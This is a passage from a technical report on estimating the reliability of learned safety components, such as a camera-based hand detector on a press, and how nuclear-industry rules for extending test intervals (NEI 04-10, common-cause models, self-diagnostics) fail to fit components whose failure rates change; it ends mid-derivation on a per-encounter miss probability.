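# Estimating the reliability of learned safety systems whose failure rates change

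## Redundant safeguards, periodic tests and unstable failure rates

A safeguard is equipment, software or a human check meant to stop a hazard from causing harm. Many safeguards, such as relief valves and emergency brakes, are idle most of the time, so their owners test them on a schedule. The time between scheduled tests is the surveillance test interval. Every test costs money and disturbs the plant, and operators often ask to lengthen the interval. They usually cite a figure for the probability that all the safeguards against a hazard fail together, and argue that it is so small that testing a little less often would hardly raise it.

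That argument assumes that the failure rate is stable. For valves and relays, engineers can often check this against long operating records. This is harder for a learned system, a component whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules, because its failure rate can change when its inputs change, when people use it differently, or when its maker replaces the model. It is therefore an open question whether an operator can still justify testing such a safeguard less often, and what evidence that would require.

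### Demands, redundancy and joint failure

For example, a metal press that an operator loads by hand might have two channels to protect the operator's fingers, either of which can stop the press alone. The first is a light curtain, a row of beams across the opening. When something breaks a beam, a controller cuts power to the press. The second is a camera above the opening, with software that detects a hand in the image and cuts the power through a separate relay.

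A demand is an occasion on which a safeguard has to act, such as a hand entering the opening while the press is closing. A channel's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that it fails to act when a demand occurs. Redundancy means having two channels where one would do, so the operator is unprotected only if both fail on the same demand. The probability of this is the joint failure probability. If each channel fails on one demand in 100 and the failures are independent, the joint failure probability is one in 10,000.

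Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities gives the joint probability only if the channels fail independently. Suppose that on one demand in 1,000 a maintenance worker has bridged both relays and forgotten to remove the bridges. The joint failure probability is then at least one in 1,000, ten times the product, however reliable the channels are otherwise. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and their models for it belong with the conventional case for less testing.

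Real protection systems have the same structure. *Technical Specification Surveillance Interval Extension Using Self-Diagnostics* (Muhlheim, Coles and colleagues, 2023) describes a pressurised water reactor with two protection trains. The trains receive trip signals from the sensor channels, process them and open the breakers that shut the reactor down. Staff check for gross sensor failures, run functional tests, calibrate whole measuring loops, exercise the voting logic and finally operate the breakers, relays and alarms.

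### Why an idle safeguard needs tests

If a relay in the press's light-curtain channel welds shut, the fault has no visible effect until someone reaches into the press. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance for inspectors from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes such silent failures from those that trip the plant for no reason and are therefore noticed. The longer the time since the last test, the more likely it is that a silent failure has already happened, so the probability of failure on demand (pfd) rises until someone finds the fault and repairs it. The single pfd that engineers quote for a safeguard is therefore an average over this cycle. If a fault is equally likely to arise on any day between yearly tests, it will have been hidden for six months on average when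 a test finds it. Testing shortens the time a failed relay goes unnoticed, but does not make the relay itself more reliable.

If an operator never tests a safeguard, it will eventually fail unnoticed. The operator will discover the failure at the next demand, which will lead to a hazardous event unless another layer of protection prevents it. Wood, an engineer at a large chlorine works in Runcorn, makes this point in *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*.

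Tests can detect only some faults. HSE gives the example of explosion-suppression canisters, which a full test would destroy. Staff cannot test some other equipment in the usual way while the process is running, and cannot test some without exposing themselves to high pressure or toxic material. Redundancy can also hide faults. If a tester pushes a rod into the opening and the press stops, the tester knows only that at least one channel works. To find a failed channel, the tester has to test each channel separately.

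Wood describes a policy that lets a real demand count as a test of a low-integrity safeguard, meaning an alarm or interlock that the site needs to cut risk by less than a factor of ten. Plant records must show that the safeguard worked within the last 12 months or so, with evidence that the whole chain worked, such as a limit switch showing that the valve closed. Safeguards that face more than two demands a year need no formal test. A recent demand counts only for alarms and devices with a single input and a single output, because a successful stop by two channels, as in the press, does not show which one caused it.

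### What a test costs

Testing can itself do harm. Around 1990, Kim, Martorell and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory tried to quantify this harm for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In *Risk Effectiveness Evaluation of Surveillance Testing*, they list four kinds of harm: a test can cause a disturbance that shuts down the plant, it wears the equipment, staff can restore the equipment incorrectly afterwards, and the safeguard may be out of service during the test. They call a test effective if the risk it removes by finding faults exceeds the risk it causes.

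Their worked example is the quarterly test of the valves that isolate a boiling water reactor's main steam lines. They estimated that each test had a 6.7% chance of causing a disturbance. These disturbances added 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ a year to the frequency of core damage, while catching faults reduced it by 5.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the quarterly test removed nearly three times as much risk as it added. Counting only disturbances as harm, testing more often than about every 50 days added more risk than it removed, and one plant in their records was testing every two weeks. For emergency diesel generators, they looked at wear instead. Monthly testing did more good than harm for 61 tests after an overhaul, or about five years, and quarterly testing did so for 111 tests, or about 28 years. They warned against relying on the diesel figures because data for any one generator were scarce and they had combined wear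 parameters from several studies.

The regulator cautiously agreed. NRC's *Line-Item Technical Specifications Improvements to Reduce Surveillance Requirements* (1993), a letter to every holder of a reactor licence, reported that most testing at power was important, but that reducing it could still improve safety and spare equipment. It found that only a small fraction of the test intervals warranted relaxation. Engineers at Wood's site, which had 4,460 instrument safeguards, also feared that bringing the 3,200 low-integrity ones up to the full standard would draw effort away from the 1,260 that mattered most.

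The case for less testing therefore rests on more than saving money, but it applies unevenly to the parts of a learned system. An engineer can replay stored images through the camera's software a million times without wearing anything out. The relay and the lens still need physical tests, and testing the software still costs money because someone has to collect images that resemble real demands and decide which outputs were wrong.

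### Why a fixed program has a failure probability

A relay's failure rate comes from physical processes, such as corrosion, that vary from one relay to the next. Software has no such processes, and a program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault. It can therefore seem odd to speak of a program's failure probability.

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, answers that the certainty attaches to the fault and not to its timing. Nobody knows when an input that triggers the fault will next turn up. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, splits the uncertainty in two: the assessor does not know which inputs trigger failures, and does not know which inputs will come. The second of these needs a name. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the demands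 and conditions met in use. With it, the pfd of a fixed program becomes a sum over all possible demands *x*:

pfd = Σ P(*x*) · F(*x*)

Here P(*x*) is the probability of demand *x* in the operational profile, and F(*x*) is 1 if the program fails on that demand and 0 otherwise. The sum assumes that the configuration stays fixed, that the system resets between demands, and that the failure judge (the procedure that decides whether an output was a failure) is always correct.

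Suppose the light curtain's controller has only one fault, which makes it miss a hand that enters while someone is changing a setting on the panel. This might happen on one demand in 10,000 in a workshop with long production runs, and on one in 200 in a workshop with short runs, where staff change settings all day. The pfd would then differ fiftyfold between the two workshops, even though the code is identical. For the same reason, the number of faults is a poor measure of reliability. Zhao recalls a classic study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each surfaced roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would cut the failure rate by 0.02 a year, compared with 0.2 for removing a single fault that surfaces every five years.

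Daniels and Tudor (2022) dispute this reasoning in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They argue that software failure rates rest on the usually false assumption that every run has the same chance of success. Their best example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fail on 29 February 2020. They also note that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, accepts statistical testing of software, while DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, does not rely on reliability models.

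Littlewood had already had this argument with Tudor on a mailing list. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Littlewood (2015) replied that the main source of uncertainty is the software's interaction with the world outside it. The leap-day case fits that reply better than it fits the objection. Those 1,460 days were consecutive and included no leap day. If a tester had drawn 1,460 dates at random from the four-year calendar, the chance of including 29 February would have been about 63%. The fault was in the sampling, so the case does not undermine the notion of a failure probability. But Daniels and Tudor are right about the practical danger, because operating experience comes in calendar order and a long record without failures is evidence only about the conditions that happened to occur.

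### Three reasons why a learned system's rate may have no stable estimate

The same construction works for learned systems. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) define the probability that a classifier misclassifies an input drawn at random from the operational profile. They also distinguish testing that estimates this probability from testing that searches for as many failing inputs as possible. Searching through odd images may show where the press camera's software fails, but that alone does not show how often it fails.

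F has a different shape for a learned system. With a written program, an engineer can sometimes argue from the code that a whole region of inputs is treated the same way. A learned system gives no such assurance, because it can label two images differently even when they look alike to a person. Zhao cites an experiment on LLaMA-2-13B, an older language model from Meta, in which changing the format of a prompt without changing its meaning shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. One success is therefore weaker evidence that the system will succeed on nearby inputs, and the assessor has to rely more heavily on counting. Counting can go wrong in three ways.

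Failures may be too rare for a test to establish their rate, even if that rate is steady. Suppose the camera channel handles 1,000 representative demands without a miss. The chance of this result is 90% if the channel's true pfd is one in 10,000, and still 37% if it is one in 1,000. The test therefore provides too little evidence to distinguish reliably between two failure rates that differ by a factor of ten.

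The conditions of use may change while the model stays the same. For example, the workshop might switch to dark gloves or move the press under a skylight, shifting P(*x*) towards images on which the classifier does badly. A failure rate whose underlying distribution changes over time is non-stationary. Even ordinary changes can have a large effect. Zhao reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's work resembled the first set and 10% the second, the failure rate would be about 13%, and with the proportions reversed it would be about 41%. These mixes are hypothetical, but a user's work could shift from one to the other over a year with no change to the model. Littlewood concluded in 2000 that nobody could test a program in one environment and use reliability models to predict how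 it would do in another. Later methods for changing conditions try to relax this limit by making further assumptions.

The maker may also update the model, and then F itself is new. For a written program, Littlewood recommends conservatively treating the program after any fix as a new one and counting only the failure-free running since that fix, because a bad fix can do unlimited damage and the earlier history carries no information about how much. His critics Daniels and Tudor would also restart the count after any change unless someone can justify keeping the old data. The rule matters more for a learned system, because retraining can alter outputs on inputs that nobody meant to affect, and the model's weights are only part of what may change. Zhao's list for a language-model service also includes the system prompt, document retrieval, filters and request routing. An operator who buys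 the service may not hear of every change.

The three problems can make each other worse. When a safeguard almost never fails, its owner has almost no chance of noticing that a recent update made it less reliable.

### Fewer tests leave less evidence of change

An operator who asks to test a safeguard less often is relying on its failure rate being low, but less frequent testing provides less of the data that would show the rate rising. This circularity affects any safeguard, but it is much more severe when the failure rate can jump than when it hardly changes.

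Suppose an update raises the pfd of the press's camera channel from 1% to 10%, while the operator's hands go into the press as often as before. Suppose also that each scheduled test presents one realistic demand. Monthly tests over the next two years provide 24 trials, with a 92% chance that at least one fails and gives warning of the problem. Testing every two months provides 12 trials and a 72% chance, and yearly testing provides two trials and a 19% chance.

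US nuclear practice offers a partial answer. According to Muhlheim and colleagues, the present process lets a plant at most double a test interval at each step and calls for additional long-term data collection. They propose going further by giving credit for self-diagnostics, the checks that digital equipment runs on itself far more often than a technician could, and using these checks to monitor performance during the longer interval. They add that self-diagnostics cannot replace every test. Self-diagnostics miss more in a learned safeguard than in the digital protection equipment they studied. A self-check can find a dead camera or corrupted memory, but it generally cannot detect that the classifier has labelled a hand as a glove lying on the bench, because that would take a second, better way of recognising hands.

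Real demands could fill part of the gap. Whenever the light curtain stops the press, someone can check whether the camera channel also signalled a stop, which gives evidence about the camera without a separate test. This comparison reveals the demands on which one channel failed and the other worked. When both fail, there is no stop to check, and the demand may go unrecorded unless it causes an injury or someone witnesses a near miss. Ordinary operation therefore provides the poorest record of joint failures, whose probability is the basis of the request for less testing.

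## How less frequent testing is justified for conventional equipment

US nuclear plants use the failure rates of single components to calculate the probability that all of a reactor's safeguards fail together, because no reactor runs long enough to measure how often this happens. They use the result to argue for longer test intervals. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US nuclear industry's trade association, set out the procedure in *Risk-Informed Technical Specifications Initiative 5b* (2007), which engineers know by its document number, NEI 04-10. The NRC approved the procedure in September 2007.

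Without NEI 04-10, a plant's test intervals are set in its technical specifications, the operating rules that form part of its licence, so changing one requires a licence amendment. A plant that adopts NEI 04-10 amends its licence once to move most of the intervals to a list it controls, while the tests stay in the licence. It can then change an interval on that list without another amendment, provided it follows the procedure and keeps records for the NRC to audit.

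The numerical part of the procedure compares the added risk with fixed limits. The plant's analysts use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the failure probabilities of the plant's parts into accident frequencies. They estimate how much the longer test interval would increase the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents a year that seriously damage the reactor core. They also estimate the increase in the frequency of large early releases, accidents in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave.

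### Choosing a test and checking the model

The procedure has 21 steps, numbered 0 to 20. A plant begins by picking a test to change, for reasons such as cost, radiation dose to staff, wear, or errors that the test itself causes. If the plant has already extended the interval between these tests under the programme, it needs three satisfactory tests in a row before extending it again, or two if the interval is longer than six months. This requirement is light, since a component that failed on one demand in ten would still pass three tests in a row 73% of the time. The evidence that the failure rate is low has to come from larger bodies of data.

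Next, the plant checks whether it ever promised the NRC to keep the present interval (steps 1 to 4). If it cannot withdraw the promise without the NRC's approval, the process ends. It then checks the quality of its risk model against NRC guidance and chooses the new interval (steps 5 and 6). This is normally the next interval in common use, so monthly becomes quarterly and half-yearly becomes yearly. NEI suggests making larger increases in phases. Muhlheim and colleagues report doubling as the limit, but going from monthly to quarterly triples the interval, and the plant in their case study proposed going from 184 days to 18 months.

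Engineers then collect considerations that the risk model leaves out (step 7), including the test history, the vendor's advice, harsh surroundings, and any benefit from the test itself, such as lubricating bearings or wiping oxide off electrical contacts. Meanwhile, analysts identify the components that only this test exercises and ask how many of their failures build up with time (step 8).

The cause of the failures can decide the result. A standby pump may fail to start because it corroded while idle, or because the strain of starting broke it. Doubling the interval between tests gives corrosion twice as long to act but does not increase the strain of starting, so only the idle-time failures count towards the added risk. An analyst who attributes too few failures to idle time will underestimate that risk. NEI therefore requires data or an engineering analysis to support any division of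 failures between the two causes. Without that support, the analyst must treat every failure as time-related.

Some components are not in the risk model. For these, the analyst can extend the model, argue qualitatively that testing less often has a negligible effect on risk, or calculate an upper bound on the effect (steps 9 to 11). The bound must be below a tenth of the usual limit for a single change. Changes justified by a qualitative argument or a bound do not count towards the plant's cumulative total, so a plant could make many of them without increasing the total.

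### Average unavailability of one channel and of two

Let λ be the rate per hour at which an idle component fails, and T the number of hours between tests. Just after a test and any repair, the component works. The chance that it has failed *t* hours later is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. A demand is equally likely to arrive at any time in the interval, so the component's pfd is the average of λt over the interval:

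pfd = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and one test a year (every 8,760 hours), the formula gives 0.00876, and the exact expression gives 0.00871. The formula assumes that λ is constant, that each test finds every fault, and that repairs take no time.

With two channels, the average probability that both have failed depends on when staff test them. If the two channels' test dates are unrelated, it is the product of the two averages, λ²T²/4. If staff test both on the same day, both channels are at their least reliable just before the next test day, and the average of (λt)² over the interval is λ²T²/3. If staff test the channels alternately, half an interval apart, one of them has always been tested within the last T/2 hours. When that channel is *t* hours past its test, the other is *t* + T/2 hours past its own, and the average of the product is 5λ²T²/24.

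| Timing of the two channels' tests | Probability that both have failed | With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ and yearly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (independent) | λ²T²/4 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Same day (sequential) | λ²T²/3 | 10.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Half an interval apart (staggered) | 5λ²T²/24 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

Every version contains T², so doubling the interval quadruples the probability that both channels have failed independently.

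### Two models of common-cause failure

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to add common causes. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable all the redundant channels at once. For two channels, the joint failure probability is then approximately

β · λT/2 + λ²T²/4

Strictly, the independent term should use only the rate of the remaining failures, (1 − β)λ, but the difference is small when β is small. The common-cause term is proportional to T, so it doubles when the interval doubles. It is usually the larger term because it depends on one unlikely event rather than two.

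The alpha-factor model starts from counts of failure events. For two channels, α₁ is the fraction of events that disabled one channel and α₂ the fraction that disabled both. In larger groups, the model can also distinguish an event that disables two channels out of four from one that disables all four, which the beta-factor model cannot do. NEI gives two formulas for a pair of channels, where Q is the total pfd of one channel:

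- tests that are not staggered: 2α₂Q / (α₁ + 2α₂)
- staggered tests: α₂Q

Suppose the records for a pair of channels contain 39 failure events, one of which disabled both channels. The 39 events caused 40 channel failures, two of them from the shared event. The formula for tests that are not staggered gives 2/40 of Q, the same as a β of 0.05. The formula for staggered tests gives 1/39 of Q, about half as much, because a shared failure is found at the next test of either channel and so stays hidden for half as long. This assumes that staff check the second channel as soon as they find that the first has failed. NEI advises plants to keep staggered tests unless they have a sound basis for their alpha factors.

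Such a basis can be hard to find. In this example, the estimate of β depends entirely on one shared event. It would have been zero if the records had contained no shared events, and about 0.1 if they had contained two.

In real plants, a single common cause can account for much of the risk. Muhlheim and colleagues cite an NRC reliability study of Westinghouse reactor protection systems, in which almost half of the system's failure probability came from the failure of a particular type of circuit card in both trains. An operator who shuts the reactor down by hand bypasses those cards, and including this manual shutdown in the calculation reduced the failure probability from 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ per demand.

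### The limits and a worked example

At step 12 the analysts compare the added risk with the limits. A single change must add less than 10⁻⁶ a year to the core damage frequency, equivalent to one accident in a million years. All changes under the programme together must add less than 10⁻⁵ a year, and this allowance applies only if the plant can reasonably show that its total core damage frequency is below 10⁻⁴ a year. The limits for large early releases are a tenth of these figures. When analysts raise a component's failure probability to reflect the longer interval, they must normally raise its common-cause terms in the same proportion.

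An invented example shows how the terms combine. A plant has two identical protection channels, each with λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a common-cause fraction β of 0.05. Its operators test the channels every six months (4,380 hours) and want to test them once a year (8,760 hours) instead. One demand occurs each year. If both channels fail, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the remaining layers of protection also fail and the core is damaged.

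| | Tests every six months | Tests every year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| pfd of one channel | 0.0044 | 0.0088 | 0.0044 |
| Both channels fail independently | 0.19 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.77 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.58 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Both channels fail from a shared cause | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Joint failure probability | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Core damage frequency per year | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

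The common-cause term makes up about four-fifths of the increase, even though it only doubles while the independent term quadruples. The added risk of 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ a year is well within the limit. An analyst who forgot common causes would have calculated an added risk of 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ a year, which is nearly five times too low.

The failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ is an estimate, so at step 14 the analysts repeat the calculation with both λ and the common-cause contribution tripled. NEI chose three because the 95th percentile of the failure-rate distribution for typical equipment is about 2.4 to 3.5 times the mean, so tripling gives a pessimistic but believable rate.

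In the example, the added risk more than quadruples to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, which is over the limit. It rises this much because the independent term depends on λ² and grows ninefold when λ triples. The added risk would reach the limit if the true λ were about 2.7 times the estimate.

After this result, NEI tells plants to consider a shorter interval, but it allows them to go ahead if the base case meets the limits and only the sensitivity case exceeds them. The plant must then give its review panel qualitative reasons for confidence. NEI's examples are that experience with the same type of component may indicate that a longer interval does not affect its failure probability, that the test may put the safeguard out of service for long enough to offset the gain from finding faults, or that the test may make an unplanned shutdown more likely. Exceeding the limits in the sensitivity study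 therefore leads to further argument, and the outcome depends on how good the plant's experience with that component is.

If the plant in the example had been testing both channels on the same day, another option would be to stagger the yearly tests. The common-cause term would then be about the same as with six-monthly tests. The added risk would be about 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ a year in the base case and about 4 × 10⁻⁷ with λ tripled, both within the limit.

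### The panel, monitoring and the return to the old interval

The results go to a panel (steps 15 and 16), which can approve the change, reject it or phase it in. NEI calls the panel "independent" in the main text and "integrated" in the appendices. NEI's sample form lists the plant's managers for engineering, maintenance and operations, a risk engineer, the test programme coordinator and a specialist in the equipment. The panel is not independent of the plant, and it is only partly independent of the analysts who did the calculation, because the risk engineer sits on it.

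After the change, the plant monitors the equipment (step 18). It has to run enough tests to produce meaningful data, use tests that can reveal early degradation, and track trends in suitable measurements. NEI acknowledges that it may take several years to collect enough data to show statistically that reliability has not declined.

Several years may be too short for a single pair of channels. With yearly tests and λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶, the plant in the example would find one failed channel about every 29 years on average. If the true rate were three times higher, it would find one about every ten years. The chance of seeing no failures in five years is 84% at the lower rate and 59% at the higher one, so a clean record would hardly distinguish between them. The plant therefore has to rely on records from many similar components and on signs of wear that appear before a failure.

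If the equipment fails a test after an extension, staff assess whether the longer interval contributed (steps 19 and 20). If it did, the panel restores the previous interval. The plant must also adjust its intervals if an update of the risk model shows that the changes now exceed the limits. After such an update, it may stop tracking changes that each added less than 5 × 10⁻⁸ a year to the core damage frequency.

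### Guides and rules in 2026

NEI 04-10 takes its limits from a 2002 revision of the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, which explains how a plant can use risk figures to justify a change to its licensing basis. NRC (2018) issued Revision 3, which has fuller guidance on defence in depth, the principle that a plant should have several layers of protection and not rely too heavily on any one. *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026), an NRC inspection procedure that took effect on 1 September 2026, still cites Revision 3. Regulatory Guide 1.177 covers technical specifications in particular. The NRC issued its Revision 2 with *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021), and an NRC list from February 2026 shows no later one.

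The inspection procedure also notes that NRC inspectors had no routine way to check that a plant's risk model still matched the plant once the agency had approved its risk-informed programme. A working group visited eight facilities and wrote guidance for such checks. Inspectors can now examine, for example, whether the engineers who modify a plant reliably inform the people who maintain its risk model. If a plant uses risk calculations to extend repair times, inspectors also check how it treats an unexpected failure. The plant must raise the common-cause probability in its calculation or take extra precautions, unless it can establish with high confidence that the redundant component does not share the cause of the failure.

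On 1 July 2026, NRC (2026) announced *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposal to rewrite much of its reactor regulation. 10 CFR 50.59 governs which changes a plant may make without prior approval. The proposal would let plants use numerical risk results to show that a change causes no "more than minimal increase" in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of malfunctions. Its summary of major provisions includes no change to test intervals, but the proposal would give risk models more weight in decisions that plants make on their own.

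### Credit for self-diagnostics

In their study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Muhlheim and colleagues proposed three approaches to using self-diagnostics within NEI 04-10, which a plant would try in order:

1. The plant calculates the added risk as if the equipment had no self-diagnostics. If the result is within the limits, the plant uses the self-checks only to monitor the equipment during the longer interval.
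2. If the result is too high, analysts include the self-checks in the risk model. A fault that the equipment reports and staff soon repair no longer stays hidden until the next test.
3. If neither calculation succeeds, the plant divides the test procedure into parts and extends the interval only for the functions that it most wants to test less often.

To include self-checks in the risk model, analysts need a figure for diagnostic coverage, the fraction of dangerous failures that the checks detect. IEC 61508 sets levels of 60%, 90% and 99%. With 90% coverage, undetected dangerous failures accumulate between tests at only a tenth of λ. In the worked example, the added risk would fall from 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ to about 0.2 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Even with λ tripled, it would be about 0.7 × 10⁻⁷, so the sensitivity case would no longer be a problem. These figures assume that repairs are prompt and that the checks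 detect shared faults as reliably as single ones.

Because coverage has such a large effect, the evidence for it matters. Muhlheim and colleagues argue that coverage can never reach 100%, since nobody knows every way the equipment can fail. They would also have analysts allow for repair mistakes by staff and for failures of the self-checks themselves. They add that the coverage calculation in IEC 61508 applies only to hardware, and they treat the software equivalent as an open question.

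A utility gave the researchers the failure records of a digital protection system. Self-diagnostics or operators had detected over 90% of the recorded failures. The researchers could not calculate coverage from this because the design details they needed were proprietary to the vendor. The records also omit any fault that no check, operator or test can reveal, which weakens the percentage as evidence.

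The data on drift, the slow loss of calibration in measuring equipment, were better. Of the ten apparent cases in the records, seven came from a device that staff used for testing, and the self-diagnostics had caught the other three. Because the self-diagnostics had missed none, the researchers estimated the rate of undetected drift as half an event divided by the total operating time, a standard convention for a count of zero. The result was less than one event per million reactor-hours. They concluded that the self-diagnostics could replace the drift calculations that plants now prepare when they request a longer interval between tests.

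The case study did not show that self-diagnostics can make an otherwise unacceptable extension acceptable. The utility calculated that the extension would add less than about 10⁻⁸ a year to the core damage frequency, even without credit for self-diagnostics. A complete failure of the system would have had little effect on the plant's risk, because a separate backup system and the operators could still respond. The plant therefore needed only the first approach. The researchers recommended further trials on a system that contributes more to a plant's risk.

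### Assumptions that a learned component breaks

This procedure suits the relay and the power supply of the press's camera channel, but not the classifier, the software that recognises hands. λT/2 describes a component that works after each test and may break before the next one. A classifier that misses hands in dark gloves does so from the day of installation, and will still do so after it passes a test. As long as the model and its inputs stay the same, the test interval does not affect the classifier's pfd.

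An analyst could therefore attribute all of the classifier's failures to the demand and none to idle time. The calculation would then show no added risk even if the plant never tested the classifier again. Another analyst, following NEI's rule for doubtful cases, would treat every failure as time-related and find that doubling the interval doubles the pfd. Neither result reflects how a classifier fails. A longer interval raises the chance that an update or a change in the inputs has made the classifier worse without anyone noticing, and the formulas have no term for this.

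The sensitivity study does not fill the gap, because its factor of three reflects how much failure rates vary for ordinary equipment, and nobody has shown that learned systems stay within it. In Zhao's reading-comprehension data, a plausible change in the mix of work would more than triple a language model's failure rate. The bad update to the press camera in the earlier example raised the pfd tenfold. Both increases exceed the 2.7 times that the request in the worked example could tolerate.

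Pooled records are also less useful for a classifier. Engineers can combine the histories of valves of the same design in similar service at 50 plants, but a classifier's records do not apply to a workshop with a different operational profile or to the next version of the model. The plant then has neither a sound source for λ nor the experience with similar components that NEI accepts when the sensitivity case exceeds the limit.

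The common-cause term is also harder to defend. In the Oak Ridge case, the plant's risk model kept the structure used for analogue equipment but had failure rates for digital components. The analysis did not treat a software failure across several channels and functions as credible, partly because the processors ran separate calculations for different functions. Two classifiers trained on the same data could miss the same hand even if they ran on separate computers, so an assessor would need direct evidence of how often they fail together.

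Returning to the old, shorter test interval is a reasonable fallback for a valve because more frequent tests find the same faults sooner. A classifier whose inputs have changed can keep passing a test that uses the old images, however often staff run it. Restoring the old interval would then achieve little unless the plant also updated the test images.

Finally, the procedure assumes that staff can tell whether a component passed. A breaker either opens or stays shut, but a classifier's test needs a failure judge to decide, for example, whether a late or uncertain detection counts as a failure. That decision affects the failure rate before any testing begins.

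## Defining what counts as a failure and under which conditions

Suppose that in 1,000 trials with a hand in the press opening, the camera channel gives no stop signal in six trials and a late one in nine. Its failure rate is 0.6% if a late signal counts as a success and 1.5% if it counts as a failure. An assessor who decides how to count late signals after seeing the results can choose the more convenient figure, so the assessor has to define failure before the test.

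### Writing a testable claim

"The camera detects hands 99% of the time" is too vague to test. It could refer to single images or to whole movements of a hand, to bare hands or gloved ones, and to a model that the maker has since replaced. A testable version for the press might read as follows, with invented figures:

| Part of the claim | Press camera |
|---|---|
| Harmful failure | No stop signal within 50 milliseconds of a hand entering the opening |
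| Unit | One entry of a hand while the press is closing |
| Operational profile | The mix of gloves, lighting and tasks that the workshop recorded from January to June |
| Version | Release 12 of the classifier, with the present camera, lens and detection threshold |
| Bound | The channel fails on fewer than 2% of entries |
| Confidence | 95% |

Zhao would add a review date and a list of changes that require a new assessment before that date. His example is a language model that answers customers' billing questions. The unit is one conversation, which ends when the customer gets an answer, gives up, reaches a turn limit or goes to a human agent. The assessor must decide in advance whether a transfer to a human is a failure. Wrong billing advice, a leak of account details and a false report that the dispute is resolved count as serious failures, but an awkward phrase does not.

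In his hypothetical test, the estimated rate of serious failures is 1.8%, which is below the limit of 2.5%, but the upper confidence bound is 2.9%. Because the upper bound exceeds the limit, the evidence does not support accepting the service, though it does not prove that the true rate is above the limit.

### Fault-finding tests and the mix of demands

Suppose the workshop's records show that 95% of entries are easy for the camera's detector, such as a bare hand in even light, and 5% are hard, such as a dark glove under glare. The detector misses 0.1% of the easy ones and 18.1% of the hard ones. Its overall miss rate is

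0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.181 = 0.01

or 1%. Hard demands make up a twentieth of the use and cause about nine-tenths of the misses.

It makes sense for a tester who wants to improve this detector to spend most of the time on dark gloves. If half the test images are hard, the detector misses 9.1% of the whole set. If the set contains only clear images of bare hands, it misses 0.1%. Both figures are correct for their test sets, but neither is the miss rate in the workshop.

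Such a test set can even show an improvement when the system has become less reliable in use. Suppose a new release misses 16.1% of hard demands instead of 18.1%, but 0.3% of easy ones instead of 0.1%. Its overall miss rate falls from 9.1% to 8.2% on the test set, where half the demands are hard, but rises from 1% to 1.09% in the workshop.

Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which searches for faults, from acceptance testing, which estimates the failure rate in use. He compares debug testing to driving practice, in which the instructor keeps returning to the difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to the driving examination. Most benchmarks are closer to debug testing, because their makers collect difficult tasks to compare models, and the mix of tasks seldom matches any particular user's.

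A fault-finding test can still be used to estimate the miss rate in use if the tester recorded which images were easy and which were hard. Weighting the two miss rates by 95% and 5% gives 1% again. This works only if the workshop knows its own mix of easy and hard demands and the hard images in the test resemble the hard demands in use. If the test set contains no wet gloves, weighting can't show how often the detector misses them.

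### From one image to a whole encounter

A camera takes many images while a hand moves into the press, and the detector may need to recognise the hand in only one of them. Suppose the camera takes ten images and the detector misses the hand in each with probability 0.1. If the misses are independent, the detector misses all ten with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If whatever causes a miss in one image causes a miss in all ten, the probability is 0.1.

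Real cases usually fall between these extremes, but they can be much worse than the independent figure. Suppose the detector misses 5% of images of bare hands and 55% of images of dark gloves, and one entry in ten involves a dark glove. The average is still 10% per image. Even if the misses within each entry are independent, the detector misses all ten images on about one entry in 4,000, which is 2.5 million times as often as you would calculate by applying the 10% average to every image.

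Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through this step for an aircraft emergency braking system. The system uses a camera to detect No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis, and alerts the crew when they approach one. It can also brake by itself, but Pai covers only the alert. An earlier safety assessment limited failures from missed signs to 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. It assumed that a flight passes two signs on average, so the detector may miss a sign with a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴.

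The aircraft's speed, the crew's reaction time and the range of the camera leave time for 12 images. The software confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six of them, so the alert fails after seven or more misses. If *p* is the chance of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, the chance of failing to confirm a sign is

Σ C(12, *i*) · *p*ⁱ · (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12

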